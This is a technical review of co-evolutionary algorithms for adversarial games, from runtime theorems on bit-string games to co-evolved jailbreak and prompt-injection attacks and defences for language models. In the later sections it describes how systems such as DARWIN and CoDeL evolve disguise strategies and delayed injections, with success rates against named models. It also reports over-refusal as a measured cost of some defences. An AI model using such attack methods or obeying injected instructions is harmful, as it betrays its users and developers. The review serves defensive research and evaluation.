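Lehre and Lin study Diagonal, a game with less feedback. The defender's payoff is 1 if |a| ≤ |d| and 0 otherwise, as in the example of lost selection pressure. They look for the solution in which both strings are all ones.

They first prove that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm fails when it joins the two strings into one candidate and uses the defender's payoff as fitness. For any constant ε below 1/4, it almost certainly needs exponential time to get within εn bits of the solution. Half of the search space has the maximum fitness of 1, so the candidate changes at random and usually has about as many zeros as ones, which keeps it far from the solution.

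The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary evolution, which was set to maximise the payoff over both strings. A weak defence then scores well if it meets a weaker attack, so the algorithm is solving a different problem from the defender's. The result shows only that co-evolution beats this particular single-population search.

The co-evolutionary algorithm keeps one defender and one attacker and changes them in turn. It makes λ mutated copies of one player and picks the copy with the highest payoff against the current opponent, breaking ties at random. When the players are close in strength, some copies will overtake the opponent, most of them by only a few 1-bits, so the two players improve together. If one player gets too far ahead, the other's copies all score the same and progress stops.

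Lehre and Lin prove that this algorithm gets within δn bits of the solution in an expected time of at most 24(2 − δ)λn evaluations, for any constant δ between 0 and 1. They assume a constant χ below 1, a start with all zeros in both strings, and a restart from there after a set number of generations. They also need

λ ≥ (264(2 − δ)n)^(4/(1 − χ)).

For n = 1,000, the theoretical bound is more than 4.8 × 10²¹ copies per generation, even at the lowest mutation rates. In their experiments, 1,000 copies were enough from random starts, and χ = 0.6 worked best among the rates they tried. They accept that the bound is probably too pessimistic.

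The solution is also not the only Nash equilibrium. A defence of all ones stops every attack, so all attacks do equally well against it, and any of them forms an equilibrium with it. Reaching the strongest attack as well matters for the theorem, but a defender would need only the all-ones defence.

In the later paper *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms on Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Game*, Lehre and Lin (2025) extend the result to full populations. They prove that PDCoEA solves Diagonal in polynomial time with high probability if mutation rates are low and populations are large, whereas two simpler algorithms that keep a single pair, including RLS-PD, do not.

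These theorems depend closely on the game. Benford and Lehre prove that another method, which evolves a probability for each bit instead of a list of strings, finds an optimal strategy for a combinatorial game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes. But they say theoretical insight into how to avoid co-evolution's failures is limited.

### DefendIt

DefendIt, a game described in *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues, 2023), is closer to a real security problem. It is like FlipIt from the previous section, except that a player can try to take several machines at once. Each bit of a strategy determines whether the player tries to take a particular machine at a particular time. If only one player tries, that player gets the machine. Otherwise, its owner stays the same. A player who exceeds a fixed budget gets a negative payoff.

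The paper proves that deciding whether a strategy can reach a given payoff against a fixed opponent is NP-complete, so computing even one best response is hard in the worst case. It proves no runtime bound for PDCoEA on this game, so the evidence on how well the algorithm works comes from experiments.

The researchers could not compute the optimum, so they compared the algorithms by testing them against saved "champions". Every 10,000 evaluations, they saved each algorithm's defender and attacker with the best worst-case payoffs. They then tested each population against all the champions saved so far, including the other algorithm's. This comparison is fairer than one based on scores from a single run, but it doesn't account for strong attacks that neither algorithm found.

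With 10 machines and 40 time steps, each strategy had 400 bits. An algorithm with a single attacker-defender pair did better than PDCoEA for the first 20,000 evaluations. PDCoEA, with 500 candidates on each side, was significantly better from 50,000 evaluations onwards. In smaller populations, adding candidates raised payoffs during the run but not at the end.

The populations never converged on a solution. Median payoffs levelled off but kept fluctuating together, and Lehre and colleagues warn that strategies can change even while payoffs stay steady. A user who watched only the payoffs might conclude that the search had finished.

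The highest workable mutation rate depended on the budgets. When both budgets were low, most candidates stayed within budget only if the mutation rate χ was at most 0.44. When both were high, most stayed within budget even at 1.0, the highest rate tested. A high budget leaves many valid strategies, so mutation is less likely to turn a valid strategy into an invalid one. This result is consistent with the ln 2 theorem, which concerns finding a small target.

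### Matrix games with noisy feedback

The payoffs in the games above are exact. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) considers players who do not know the payoff table and see only a noisy result after each round. Each player has m options, and the true payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Lin's algorithm, COEBL, keeps the average result for each cell of the table. In every round it "mutates" these averages by adding a random amount. This amount is larger and more optimistic for cells with few observations, which makes the player try options it has little data on. COEBL then solves the mutated table by linear programming and adopts the new mixed strategy if its worst-case payoff in that table is higher than the old strategy's.

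The theorem concerns regret instead of runtime. If V is the payoff at equilibrium and r_t is the payoff in round t, the Nash regret after T rounds is the expected value of

Σₜ (V − r_t).

Lin proves that the total loss over T rounds is at most 2√(2cTm² log(2T²m²)) when T is at least 2m² and the noise has limited spread. Here c, which must be at least 8, controls the size of the mutations. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, even against an opponent who plays best responses. Lin also reports better results than three standard learning methods on several test games.

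For the two-detector game, with c = 8, the bound on the average loss drops to 0.05 after about 3.3 million rounds. Lin does not analyse how long the algorithm takes to find an equilibrium.

Low regret in a single run also does not show that the players have reached an equilibrium. In the cycle of best replies, the defender averages 0.55, exactly the equilibrium payoff, so its regret over each full cycle is zero, yet the strategies never stop changing. The theorem is stronger than an observed payoff record because it covers every opponent, while the record covers only the opponents in that run.

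### From bit strings to a trained classifier

In Bilinear and Diagonal, every string with the same number of ones has the same payoff. A game with 1,000 bits therefore has only 1,001 different strategies for each player, and a linear program could solve it from a table of about a million payoffs. Neural networks, by contrast, may have millions of weights, and two with nearly the same weights can make different mistakes.

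The theorems also assume a game with a known pure equilibrium. Classifier games with non-convex payoffs may have no pure equilibrium for the algorithm to find, in which case this kind of runtime theorem would not apply. A mixed equilibrium may exist, but PDCoEA returns individual strings. A string could represent a mixture of two detectors by encoding p, but a mixture of several trained networks would need an encoding that holds all of them.

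Evaluation also differs. Computing |a| and |d| takes almost no time and always gives the same answer, but scoring a classifier means training it and testing it on a sample, with some randomness in both. Lin's analysis allows for noise, but only with a fixed table of options. With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 attacks, the regret bound guarantees nothing for about the first 3.8 billion rounds, because it stays above one per round.

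The mutation threshold is the easiest result to apply elsewhere because it does not depend on the payoffs. Suppose a defender uses PDCoEA to select from 100 features, with one bit per feature and a mutation rate of 1% per bit. Each child then has one flipped bit on average, which is above the threshold of 0.69, so even a string that won every comparison would average fewer than one exact copy per generation. Copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation would prevent this loss in an ordinary genetic algorithm, but it helps less in co-evolution because the best candidate against the current attackers may not be the best against the next generation of them.

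## Experiments with co-evolved attacks and defences

Researchers tried co-evolution on computer networks and malware well before they applied it to language models. In RIVALS, a project by O'Reilly, Hemberg and colleagues, attackers and defenders evolve on a simulated peer-to-peer network. An attacker chooses which servers to disable and for how long, and a defender chooses how to route messages around them. Fitness scores reward defenders for completing tasks and attackers for causing disruption, with a penalty on both sides for the resources used. *Investigating Coevolutionary Archive Based Genetic Algorithms on Cyber Defense Networks* (2017) compared several ways of archiving past opponents. The project's own variant found good strategies more consistently without running more slowly, but it no longer guaranteed steady improvement.

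In *Coevolution of Mobile Malware and Anti-Malware*, Sen, Aydogan and Aysan (2018) evolved malicious apps together with detectors that inspect an app without running it.

Recent work on language models uses "co-evolution" more loosely. Each of the four systems discussed here trains a single defender by gradient descent, and only two use genetic operators as a main source of new attacks.

### What evolves and what trains

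Three of the systems defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The fourth defends agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or banking software, against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker plants instructions in a document or message that the agent will read.

CEMMA is the closest of the four to an ordinary genetic algorithm. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it to train models that accept images as well as text. Each candidate is an image with a written request. The image stays fixed, and a second language model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the text using three operators. Mutation rewords one prompt, and crossover transfers the structure of a successful prompt to a failed one. The third operator,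 modelled on differential evolution, applies the difference between a successful prompt and a failed one to another prompt.

A judge, also a language model, scores each response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, or −1 if the response is irrelevant. The best successes become parents, and all successes go into an archive. After each generation, the program fine-tunes the defender to refuse the archived prompts, mixing in harmless conversations. The search covers only 60 prompts, 20 in each of three generations, and the first 20 come straight from existing benchmarks.

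*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) evolves reusable strategies, rather than individual prompts, for disguising a request. New strategies come from crossover and mutation, from refining failed attempts, and from public sources. A strategy enters the pool if it differs enough from the existing ones and succeeds often enough against a test model. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200, and the attacker learns from failures which ones to combine. The defender is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. For each training prompt, the attacker tries several disguises, and the guard trains on the first one it misclassifies.

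Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, defend agents against injected instructions. Their attacker uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options and spends more trials on branches that have done well. The tree first sets when the injected text appears, then the type of attack, then the wording. The value of a branch is

success rate × average delay + a bonus for rarely tried branches.

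The delay is the time between the agent reading the injected text and first acting on it, as a share of the run. Ignoring the bonus, an attack that always works after 10% of the run scores 0.10, while one that works 30% of the time after half the run scores 0.15. The search can therefore rank a slower attack above one that succeeds more often. Yang and colleagues favour slow attacks because existing defences tend to miss them.

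CoDeL runs for up to 12 rounds. In each round, it tries 15 attacks per task and then updates the agent, by fine-tuning in the first round and by reinforcement learning after that. A complete run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, and its roughly 2,000 calls to the model that writes the attacks cost about $20.

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is also presented as co-evolution, but its method is repeated fine-tuning. It trains a guard model that turns a suspicious request into safety instructions for the main model. A scoring model rates the reply from 1 to 10, and during training the guard tries up to 15 times to reach 8.5. Pairs of better and worse attempts become training data. The paper describes an attack generator that improves alongside the guard, but the training setup lists only 80 harmful requests, two existing attack methods and one target model.

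| System | Source of attacks | Score that guides the search or training | What trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEMMA | genetic search over prompts | judge's rating of the response | the model itself |
| DARWIN | growing pool of strategies, some bred by crossover and mutation | success rate against a test model, then feedback from the guard | a separate guard |
| CoDeL | tree search | success rate times delay | the agent's own model |
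| EvoDefense | two existing attack methods | safety rating of the reply | a separate guard |

In their survey, Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish methods in which selection and variation determine the solutions from "evolution-inspired" systems that repeatedly generate, test and keep updates.

### Evolving attacks compared with fixed ones

To show that co-evolution helps, an experiment has to compare it with ordinary training on attacks that don't evolve. DARWIN has the clearest comparison because its variants used the same budget and the same number of training samples. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each guard flagged, averaged over nine benchmarks.

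| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, the starting point | 84.7% |
| Trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Trained on new attacks from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Trained on new attacks from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Evolving pool, but no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full system | 95.0% |

The full system gained 10.3 percentage points over the starting guard. A fixed pool of 200 strategies gave 7.8 of those points, so evolving the pool alongside the guard added 2.5.

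The attacker's success depended partly on its genetic operators and partly on strategies from outside sources. The full attacker succeeded on 78.2% of requests against the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded on 56.5% without crossover and mutation, and on 52.0% without the outside strategies.

Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 0.364 with no defence, 0.097 after training on a static set of attacks, and 0.042 with the full CoDeL system. The best of nine other defences had a rate of 0.046. With Llama-3.1-8B, CoDeL's rate was 0.051, and three other defences had lower rates.

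During training, the attack success rate fell from 0.294 to 0.032 over ten rounds. The attacks and the agent were both changing, so this fall alone doesn't show that the agent got stronger. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues froze the agent and let only the attacks improve, and the success rate rose from 0.273 to 0.662. When the search ignored delay, the rate reached only about 0.510, so favouring slow attacks also helped the search find more successful ones.

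CEMMA's comparison is much smaller. Shi and colleagues report that attacks from held-out benchmarks succeeded against the model Qwen3-VL-8B 20.9% of the time before training, 7.69% after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset and 2.53% after CEMMA. The last two percentages fit counts of 6 out of 78 and 2 out of 79. If those are the counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between two equally good defences more than a quarter of the time. On the more vulnerable model LLaVA-1.5-7B, one familiar type of attack succeeded 50% of the time after training on fixed data and 10% after CEMMA, but those figures would fit tests of only about ten prompts each.

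### Attacks the defender had not seen

Yang and colleagues ran their trained agent on two further suites of attacks, without retraining it. On AutoDojo, the attack success rate was 0.081 for their agent and 0.189 for the next best defence, Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, the rates were 0.124 for their agent and 0.1745 for Meta-SecAlign, again the next best. These tests included only three other defences and omitted RETA and SecOPD, which were designed to resist adaptive injections and did well in the main experiments.

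According to Yang and colleagues, AutoDojo and ASPI both adapt their injections to the defence under test. If so, the attacks targeted the final agent, as a test of this kind should. AutoDojo's title supports this, since it describes adaptive black-box attacks. ASPI's title is about agents becoming more vulnerable when they ask for clarification, so the claim about ASPI rests on Yang and colleagues' description. They give no attack budget for either suite.

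The meaning of the 0.081 attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker had per task. Suppose it had one. If each attempt had an independent 8.1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 57% of tasks. If 8.1% of tasks were always vulnerable and the rest never were, ten attempts would succeed on 8.1%. The figure would be more reassuring if it came from hundreds of attempts per task.

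A third test, LatentDojo, contains 132 attacks that CoDeL's search found in the run with the frozen agent. The trained agent had not seen these attacks, and it resisted them better than the other defences did at every delay. But its training attacks came from the same search method, attack-writing model and starting templates, so LatentDojo tests it on new attacks similar to those it trained on.

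The strongest evidence that co-evolution helps against unfamiliar attacks comes from DARWIN. Qi and colleagues excluded some families of attack from training, then tested guards from different stages on them. The attack success rate was 54% against the guard trained when the pool had 50 attack strategies, and 26% when it had 200. Evolving the pool without feedback from the guard reduced the rate only to 38%, and keeping the pool at 50 strategies left it at 49%. The difference between 38% and 26% isolates the effect of adapting to the guard.

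EvoDefense's main results come from transfer attacks, which an attacker builds against the undefended model and then reuses against the defended one. PAIR, an attack method not used in training, succeeded against Qwen-7B 41.9% of the time without the defence and 8.1% with it. Li and colleagues also ran another method, AutoDAN-Turbo, directly against four defended models, with at most 20 iterations per request. It succeeded 5.6% to 11.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% to 8.8% when they reused attacks it had built against the undefended models.

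AutoDAN-Turbo was one of the two methods used in training, so this test does not measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack. The direct version was also weaker against at least one model, undefended Qwen-7B, where it succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the attacks prepared for the transfer test.

CEMMA's loop ends by updating the defender, which Shi and colleagues then test against existing benchmark attacks. These tests include no attacks evolved against the final defender.

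### What a low attack success rate shows

Qi and colleagues ran seven attack methods on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with the same limit of 60 queries per request. Four of them show how widely the attack success rate varies with the attacker:

| Attack method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 1.5% | 35.5% | 58.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 11.2% | 48.7% | 79.2% |
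| MAGIC | 36.2% | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| DARWIN | 78.2% | 93.7% | 99.7% |

An evaluator using only TAP would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost immune. CoDeL's 0.081 likewise shows only that the tested attackers succeeded less often against it than against the other defences, and is not a measure of its exploitability.

Results on fixed prompts are even less informative. Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of HarmBench's requests as written, yet DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of them past it, using 2.7 queries on average. The 95.0% reported for DARWIN's own guard is also an average over fixed benchmarks, so it doesn't mean an adaptive attacker would succeed only 5% of the time.

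Attackers can sometimes find a better attack without an elaborate search. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal the same, so that the agent would carry on with its normal work for a few steps before doing any harm. The attack success rate rose from 0.083 to 0.542 against the guard TSGuard and from 0.062 to 0.208 against Meta-SecAlign.

A more demanding test of CoDeL would be to freeze the final agent and run the tree search against it for ten more rounds. The search more than doubled its success rate against the original agent when that agent was frozen. A much smaller rise against the trained agent would be better evidence of robustness than the fall in the attack success rate during training.

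### The cost to normal usefulness

A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so the experiments also measure how well each system handles harmless work. In CoDeL this trade-off is built into the rewards. At each step, the agent gets 3.2 points for continuing the task when the content is harmless and loses 10.5 for carrying out an attack. If it declines and stops, it loses 0.5 in either case. If p is the probability of an attack, stopping is better when

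3.2(1 − p) − 10.5p < −0.5,

which means when p is above 27%. Yang and colleagues chose the penalties with this threshold in mind. Increasing the largest penalty from 8 to 12 points would lower the threshold to 20.9%, and they expected the agent to refuse too much at that level.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained agent completed 77.9% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, up from 63.2% before training. That improvement probably comes partly from practice on AgentDojo's kinds of task, so it doesn't show that the agent kept its other skills. Agents using some competing defences completed far fewer tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, MELON had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 0.017, but the agent completed only 18.2% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 81.9% under CoDeL.

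DARWIN's guard passes nearly all ordinary prompts. On two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it passes 97.6% and 80.0%. Qi and colleagues improved these results by disguising harmless training prompts in the same ways as harmful ones, since a guard trained on disguises only in harmful prompts can learn to block the disguise itself. Without the disguises on harmless prompts, the pass rate on the second benchmark fell to 59.0%, and without the harmless half of the training it fell to 25.0%.

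CEMMA's model refused none of the harmless prompts in its test. The published refusal rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 prompts. If so, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Adding AdaShield, a set of defensive instructions, raised refusals of harmless prompts to 7.5% for CEMMA's model and 40% for the model trained on fixed data.

Li and colleagues measured how often an evaluator model rated the defended model's answers above those of an older system. That share fell by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points on all seven models they tested.

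### Errors by automatic judges

All four systems use language models to score responses, both during training and in at least some of the tests. Yang and colleagues checked their judges against labels from three human experts. On AgentDojo, the attack judge correctly classified 37 of 40 successful attacks and 38 of 40 failed ones, so it misclassified 5% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, a perfect defence would appear to have an attack success rate of 0.05, which is higher than CoDeL's 0.042.

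The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the benchmarks than it did in validation. There, it raised false alarms in 7.5% and 10% of failed attacks from two other collections of injection attacks, yet CoDeL scored as low as 0.010 and 0.000 on those collections. The validation samples also contained only 40 attacks each, so the true false-alarm rate on AgentDojo could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A difference as small as 0.042 against 0.046 is therefore weak evidence that either defence is better.

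Judging errors can accumulate during training. CoDeL uses another judge to reward safe steps, and on AgentDojo that judge recognised 31 of 34 harmful steps. If the three it missed share a pattern, training will not adequately penalise that pattern, and the agent can learn it. In the genetic search, prompts whose responses the judge overrates are more likely to become parents. CEMMA guards against one such error by checking that the response addresses the original harmful request. But Qwen3-Max generated the attacks in the co-evolution experiment and was also the judge when Shi and colleagues tested the attacker. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that such judges agree with people.

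In DARWIN, the judge counted 93.7% of the attacks on GPT-5.5 as successful, but the responses averaged only 0.53 on a graded scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no success rate does not distinguish vague answers from detailed ones.

Two results in the EvoDefense paper also suggest problems with the measurements. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded in 6.3% of its searches against the defended Qwen-7B. If every failed search had used its full 20 iterations, the average would have been at least 18.8 iterations, but the paper reports 15.6. Many failed searches may have stopped early because the attack's own scorer wrongly counted a success, in which case running them longer might have found more real successes. Alternatively, the average may leave out some runs.

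The other result concerns SelfDefend, a competing defence that adds a second model to detect harmful requests. According to the paper, SelfDefend raised AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate against Claude 4.5 Haiku from 4.1% to 73.8%. A detector that only blocks requests should not make a model easier to attack, so the higher figure may be the share of attacks that the detector missed, including those that Claude would have refused anyway.

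### Tests by other researchers

The results for CEMMA, DARWIN, CoDeL and EvoDefense all come from the groups that built them. Shi, Yang, Qi and their colleagues have released code, so independent tests are possible.

Qi and colleagues tested two earlier systems, LSA and MAGIC, whose developers had trained defenders against attackers that also learned during training. DARWIN's attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every released defender from both projects. Two of DARWIN's authors also co-wrote MAGIC, so only the test of LSA came from a separate group. Qi and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older defenders were weak, but a success rate above 92% is hard to explain by small differences in how they judged whether an attack succeeded.

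## Whether non-convex payoffs call for a genetic algorithm

Researchers have used evolutionary search on spam filters, image classifiers, patrol routes and language models, and the case for it is nearly always the same:

1. The players' payoffs are non-convex or have no formula.
2. Exact methods and gradient methods therefore fail.
3. A genetic algorithm needs neither convexity nor gradients.
4. So a genetic algorithm will find the equilibrium.

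Dong and colleagues make this case more carefully. They consider evolutionary search well suited to problems with black-box feedback and discrete choices, but don't claim that it finds an equilibrium. Liu and Chawla did claim this for the spam game in which their search stopped at the lower of two peaks.

### Some non-convex problems have a convex equivalent

Whether a payoff is convex can depend on how the problem is written. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, study a spammer who turns a message x into x′ to minimise

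min(0, f(x′)) + c(x′, x),

where f is the filter's suspicion score, which is negative for messages that get through, and c is the cost of the change. Suppose that x is a single number, f(x′) = x′, the original message is at 1 and the cost is 0.2(x′ − 1)². Leaving the message alone gives a total of 0. The best choice is −1.5, which gives −0.25, but every small change from 1 makes the total worse. A search that takes small steps would never leave.

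Dropping the "min" leaves f(x′) + c(x′, x), which is convex here and has its only minimum at −1.5. Li and Vorobeychik prove that the two versions have the same solution if f is convex, the features are continuous and the best choice in the original problem gets past the filter. The convex solution must also be compared with leaving the message alone. If the cost is 0.3(x′ − 1)², the convex version returns −0.67 with a total of 0.17, and the spammer would do better not to change the message. The printed procedure would still return −0.67, because it accepts any solution that gets past the filter.

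Randomising can also remove non-convexity. A defender choosing one of ten trained networks cannot move gradually from one to another. But if the defender draws a network at random, the expected payoff is linear in the ten probabilities, whatever the networks' internal structure.

Supporters of genetic algorithms can fairly reply that both tricks have limited use, since a neural network's score is rarely convex in its input and someone has to supply the ten networks. Many realistic payoffs do stay non-convex, but that alone doesn't rule out the other methods.

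### When the attacker's reply has a formula

In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model, the convex loss and squared penalty described earlier give the attacker a single best response. Benfield and colleagues point out that this also requires data that can move anywhere in the feature space. A solver can then replace the attacker's problem with the condition that the slope of the attacker's objective is zero, so the defender solves one problem instead of two nested ones.

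A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose that a filter scores a message as w·x, the weighted sum of its features, and that the spammer moves x to x̂ to minimise

w·x̂ + (λ/2)‖x̂ − x‖².

The slope is zero at x̂ = x − w/λ, which lowers the score to w·x − ‖w‖²/λ. A defender who trains with the loss used in support vector machines then has a loss on this message of

max(0, 1 − w·x + ‖w‖²/λ).

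This is convex in w, and so is the loss on legitimate messages, which don't change. So the defender can find the global optimum with standard software, and a genetic algorithm could at best match it.

The conditions exclude many real filters. Many filters record only whether each word is present, so their features cannot take values between 0 and 1. Brückner and Scheffer avoid this problem by first converting the data into continuous features.

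### An integer program for word lists

Li and Vorobeychik designed their main method for such yes-or-no features. The defender trains a linear classifier, and each malicious message in the training data represents one attacker, who looks for the cheapest change that gets it through. The whole game becomes a mixed-integer linear program. For each attacker i, a variable zₐᵢ equals 1 if the attacker uses attack a and 0 otherwise, and exactly one of these variables is 1. The constraint that makes the choice a best response is

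Σₐ zₐᵢLₐᵢ ≤ Lₐ′ᵢ + M(1 − rₐ′) for every attack a′,

where Lₐᵢ is the cost of attack a to attacker i, M is a very large number, and rₐ′ is 1 if a′ gets past the classifier. If a′ gets through, the chosen attack cannot cost more than a′. If the classifier blocks a′, the M makes the constraint irrelevant.

With 200 features there are about 10⁶⁰ possible messages, so the program cannot list them all. It starts with a few random attacks and finds the best classifier against them. It then computes each attacker's reply to that classifier, adds the replies to the set of attacks and finds the best classifier again, repeating until no new attacks appear. To reduce the work further, it groups the attackers into 100 clusters.

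*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, an earlier paper by Li and Vorobeychik on the same method, compared the integer program with Brückner and Scheffer's method on two collections of email and one of internet advertisements. The integer program had clearly lower error in every case tested, but it had an advantage because the simulated attackers followed the same model of cost and query limits that it was designed for.

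The later paper calls the solution optimal, but the earlier paper's description, "locally optimal", is safer. The program evaluates each classifier only against the attacks currently on its list. It may therefore reject a classifier to which the attackers' true best responses are unlisted attacks that would do the defender less harm. The loop does not correct this mistake, because it computes best responses only to the classifiers it selects. The problem would not arise in a zero-sum game, where an attack that is better for the attacker is always worse for the defender. The clustering and the approximate search for best responses add further error.

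The method is also limited to linear classifiers and does not scale well. For other models, Li and Vorobeychik propose RAD, which retrains the classifier on every successful attack found so far. When RAD stops, the attackers' replies to the final classifier are already in the training data. The training loss is therefore at least as high as the loss those replies cause, so RAD minimises an upper bound on the damage. In their experiments, RAD took 5 to 20 rounds and did nearly as well as the integer program. The bound assumes that the attack search finds the attackers' actual replies.

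### A table of attacks and defences

A payoff without a formula doesn't rule out an exact method either, because the players can measure it. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, do this with a framework called GaME. They take a fixed list of defences and a fixed list of attacks, run every attack against every defence, and record the share of images that the defence still classifies correctly. If R(d, a) is that share and λ_d is the probability of using defence d, the defender solves the linear program

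maximise r, subject to Σ_d λ_d R(d, a) ≥ r for every attack a,

with probabilities that add up to 1. The solution is the best mixture for that table, however non-convex the networks are.

They used seven defences and 28 attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with one attack aimed at each defence and one at each pair of defences. They also let the defender combine several networks by vote. In some versions, the defender could reject an image as an attack when the vote was tied. They built the table from 800 images per attack and tested the mixtures on 200 others.

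| Defence | Lowest accuracy under any of the attacks | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45% | 82% |
| Equal mixture, one network at a time | 51.6% | 89% |
| GaME mixture, one network at a time | 56.4% | 86% |
| GaME mixture, votes of up to four networks | 62.9% | 93.7% |
| GaME mixture, votes of up to three with rejection | 82.3% | 82.9% |

Evaluating the defences on all the attacked images and solving the game took 2.9 hours on a desktop computer. Combining the votes and solving the largest version of the game took about five minutes of that time. A genetic algorithm could use the same table to search for the mixture, but it could not find a better one than the linear program does.

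The result depends on what the two lists contain, and an attack designed later can change it completely. Rathbun and colleagues attacked a simple detector made of two undefended networks, which rejects an image when the networks disagree. Its accuracy was 60.4% under their standard attack on pairs of networks. When they changed the attack to try to make both networks give the same wrong answer, accuracy fell to 10.4%.

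Evolutionary search could still help by proposing new attacks and defences for the table, while the linear program computes the mixture. The Nash memory described earlier works this way.

### Non-convex replies

Pessimistic bilevel optimisation handles an attacker whose problem is non-convex and may have several best responses. Benfield and colleagues write the defender's loss as F(w, θ) and the attacker's as f(w, θ), where w is the classifier and θ describes the attacker's data. The defender solves

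min_w max_θ F(w, θ), subject to f(w, θ) ≤ φ(w),

where φ(w) is the lowest loss the attacker can reach against w. The constraint allows only best responses, and the max picks the one that hurts the defender most. Unlike the zero-slope condition, this definition of a best response is correct even when the attacker's loss has several valleys.

Benfield and colleagues turn the problem into a system of equations and solve it with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard numerical method that uses derivatives. Both losses must be twice differentiable. Because text is discrete, they make the attacker's choice continuous by having the attacker set the parameters of a probability distribution over words and draw messages from it. This method produced the more accurate predictions mentioned earlier. But the equations can hold at a point that is only locally optimal, so this method, like a genetic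 algorithm, may miss the global solution.

### Estimating gradients from queries

Zeroth-order methods need only payoff values. They try small random changes to a strategy and estimate the slope from the results. With q random directions v₁ to v_q, drawn from a normal distribution, and a small step μ, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [(f(x + μvᵢ) − f(x))/μ] vᵢ.

In zeroth-order min-max optimisation, the minimising player steps against its estimated gradient and the maximising player steps along its own. Neither needs access to the other's internals.

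The number of queries, q, needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of variables, n. For a small μ, the average squared error of the estimate is (n + 1)/q times the squared length of the true gradient. A typical error of 10% therefore requires about 100(n + 1) queries, or roughly 300,000 for a colour image with 3,072 values. Practical methods, such as SPSA in attacks on fixed models, use far fewer queries and take noisy steps.

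Even exact gradients may not lead to an equilibrium. In the two-detector game, the detection rate is 0.55 + 1.2(p − 5/12)(r − 1/2), where p is the probability that the defender runs A and r is the probability that the attacker evades B. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 0.12²), or about 1.007. The distance doubles after about 100 rounds, unless the players first reach a limit such as p = 1. This payoff is linear in each player's choice, so non-convexity isn't the cause. Averaging the players' past strategies can fix the problem in simple games like this one.

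When the payoff is non-convex, gradient steps can also end at a poor local solution, and the query bounds described earlier show that finding any local solution can take exponentially many queries. Zeroth-order methods need a payoff that changes with small steps, so they are of little use for choosing which links to add to a graph.

Exact and gradient methods do fail on some non-convex games, but for different reasons. To justify a genetic algorithm, a researcher would have to show that the classifier isn't linear, that the important attacks are too numerous to list in a table, and that small changes in strategy give no useful gradient. All three conditions hold, for example, when an attacker rewrites prompts for a language model that returns only text.

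### What a genetic algorithm needs instead

A genetic algorithm can run without convexity or gradients, but fitness must vary between candidates so that selection can favour some over others. Crossover and mutation must also produce children that keep some of their parents' quality. Dong and colleagues note that designers have to fit these operators to how candidates are represented in each problem.

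The evolved attack on graph networks shows how much this design work matters. Improving its mutation and fitness function halved the model's accuracy under attack. Both versions were genetic algorithms running on the same non-convex problem, so the gain came from what the researchers knew about graphs.

### What the no-free-lunch results cover

A method that can run on every problem will not necessarily do well on them. In the extreme case, the original no-free-lunch theorem shows that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible payoff function with equal weight. On that average, a genetic algorithm is no better than random search. Wolpert and Macready summarise the theorem's conditions in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*. The sets of candidates and possible scores are finite, repeated visits to a candidate are not counted, and the measure of performance depends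 only on the scores the algorithm has seen.

The theorem shows that an algorithm needs to suit the regularities of its problem to beat random search. It does not show that genetic algorithms are bad at attacking spam filters, because real payoffs are more regular than most of the functions it averages over, in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. The theorem also doesn't necessarily apply to methods such as branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers use to rule out whole groups of candidates without testing them.

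The no-free-lunch theorem does not always apply to co-evolution. Wolpert and Macready consider training games that produce a champion, such as a defence. They measure the champion by its worst payoff against any opponent's reply, including replies that never came up in training. This measure depends on more than the scores observed in training, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Some algorithms are then better than others even when averaged over all possible problems.

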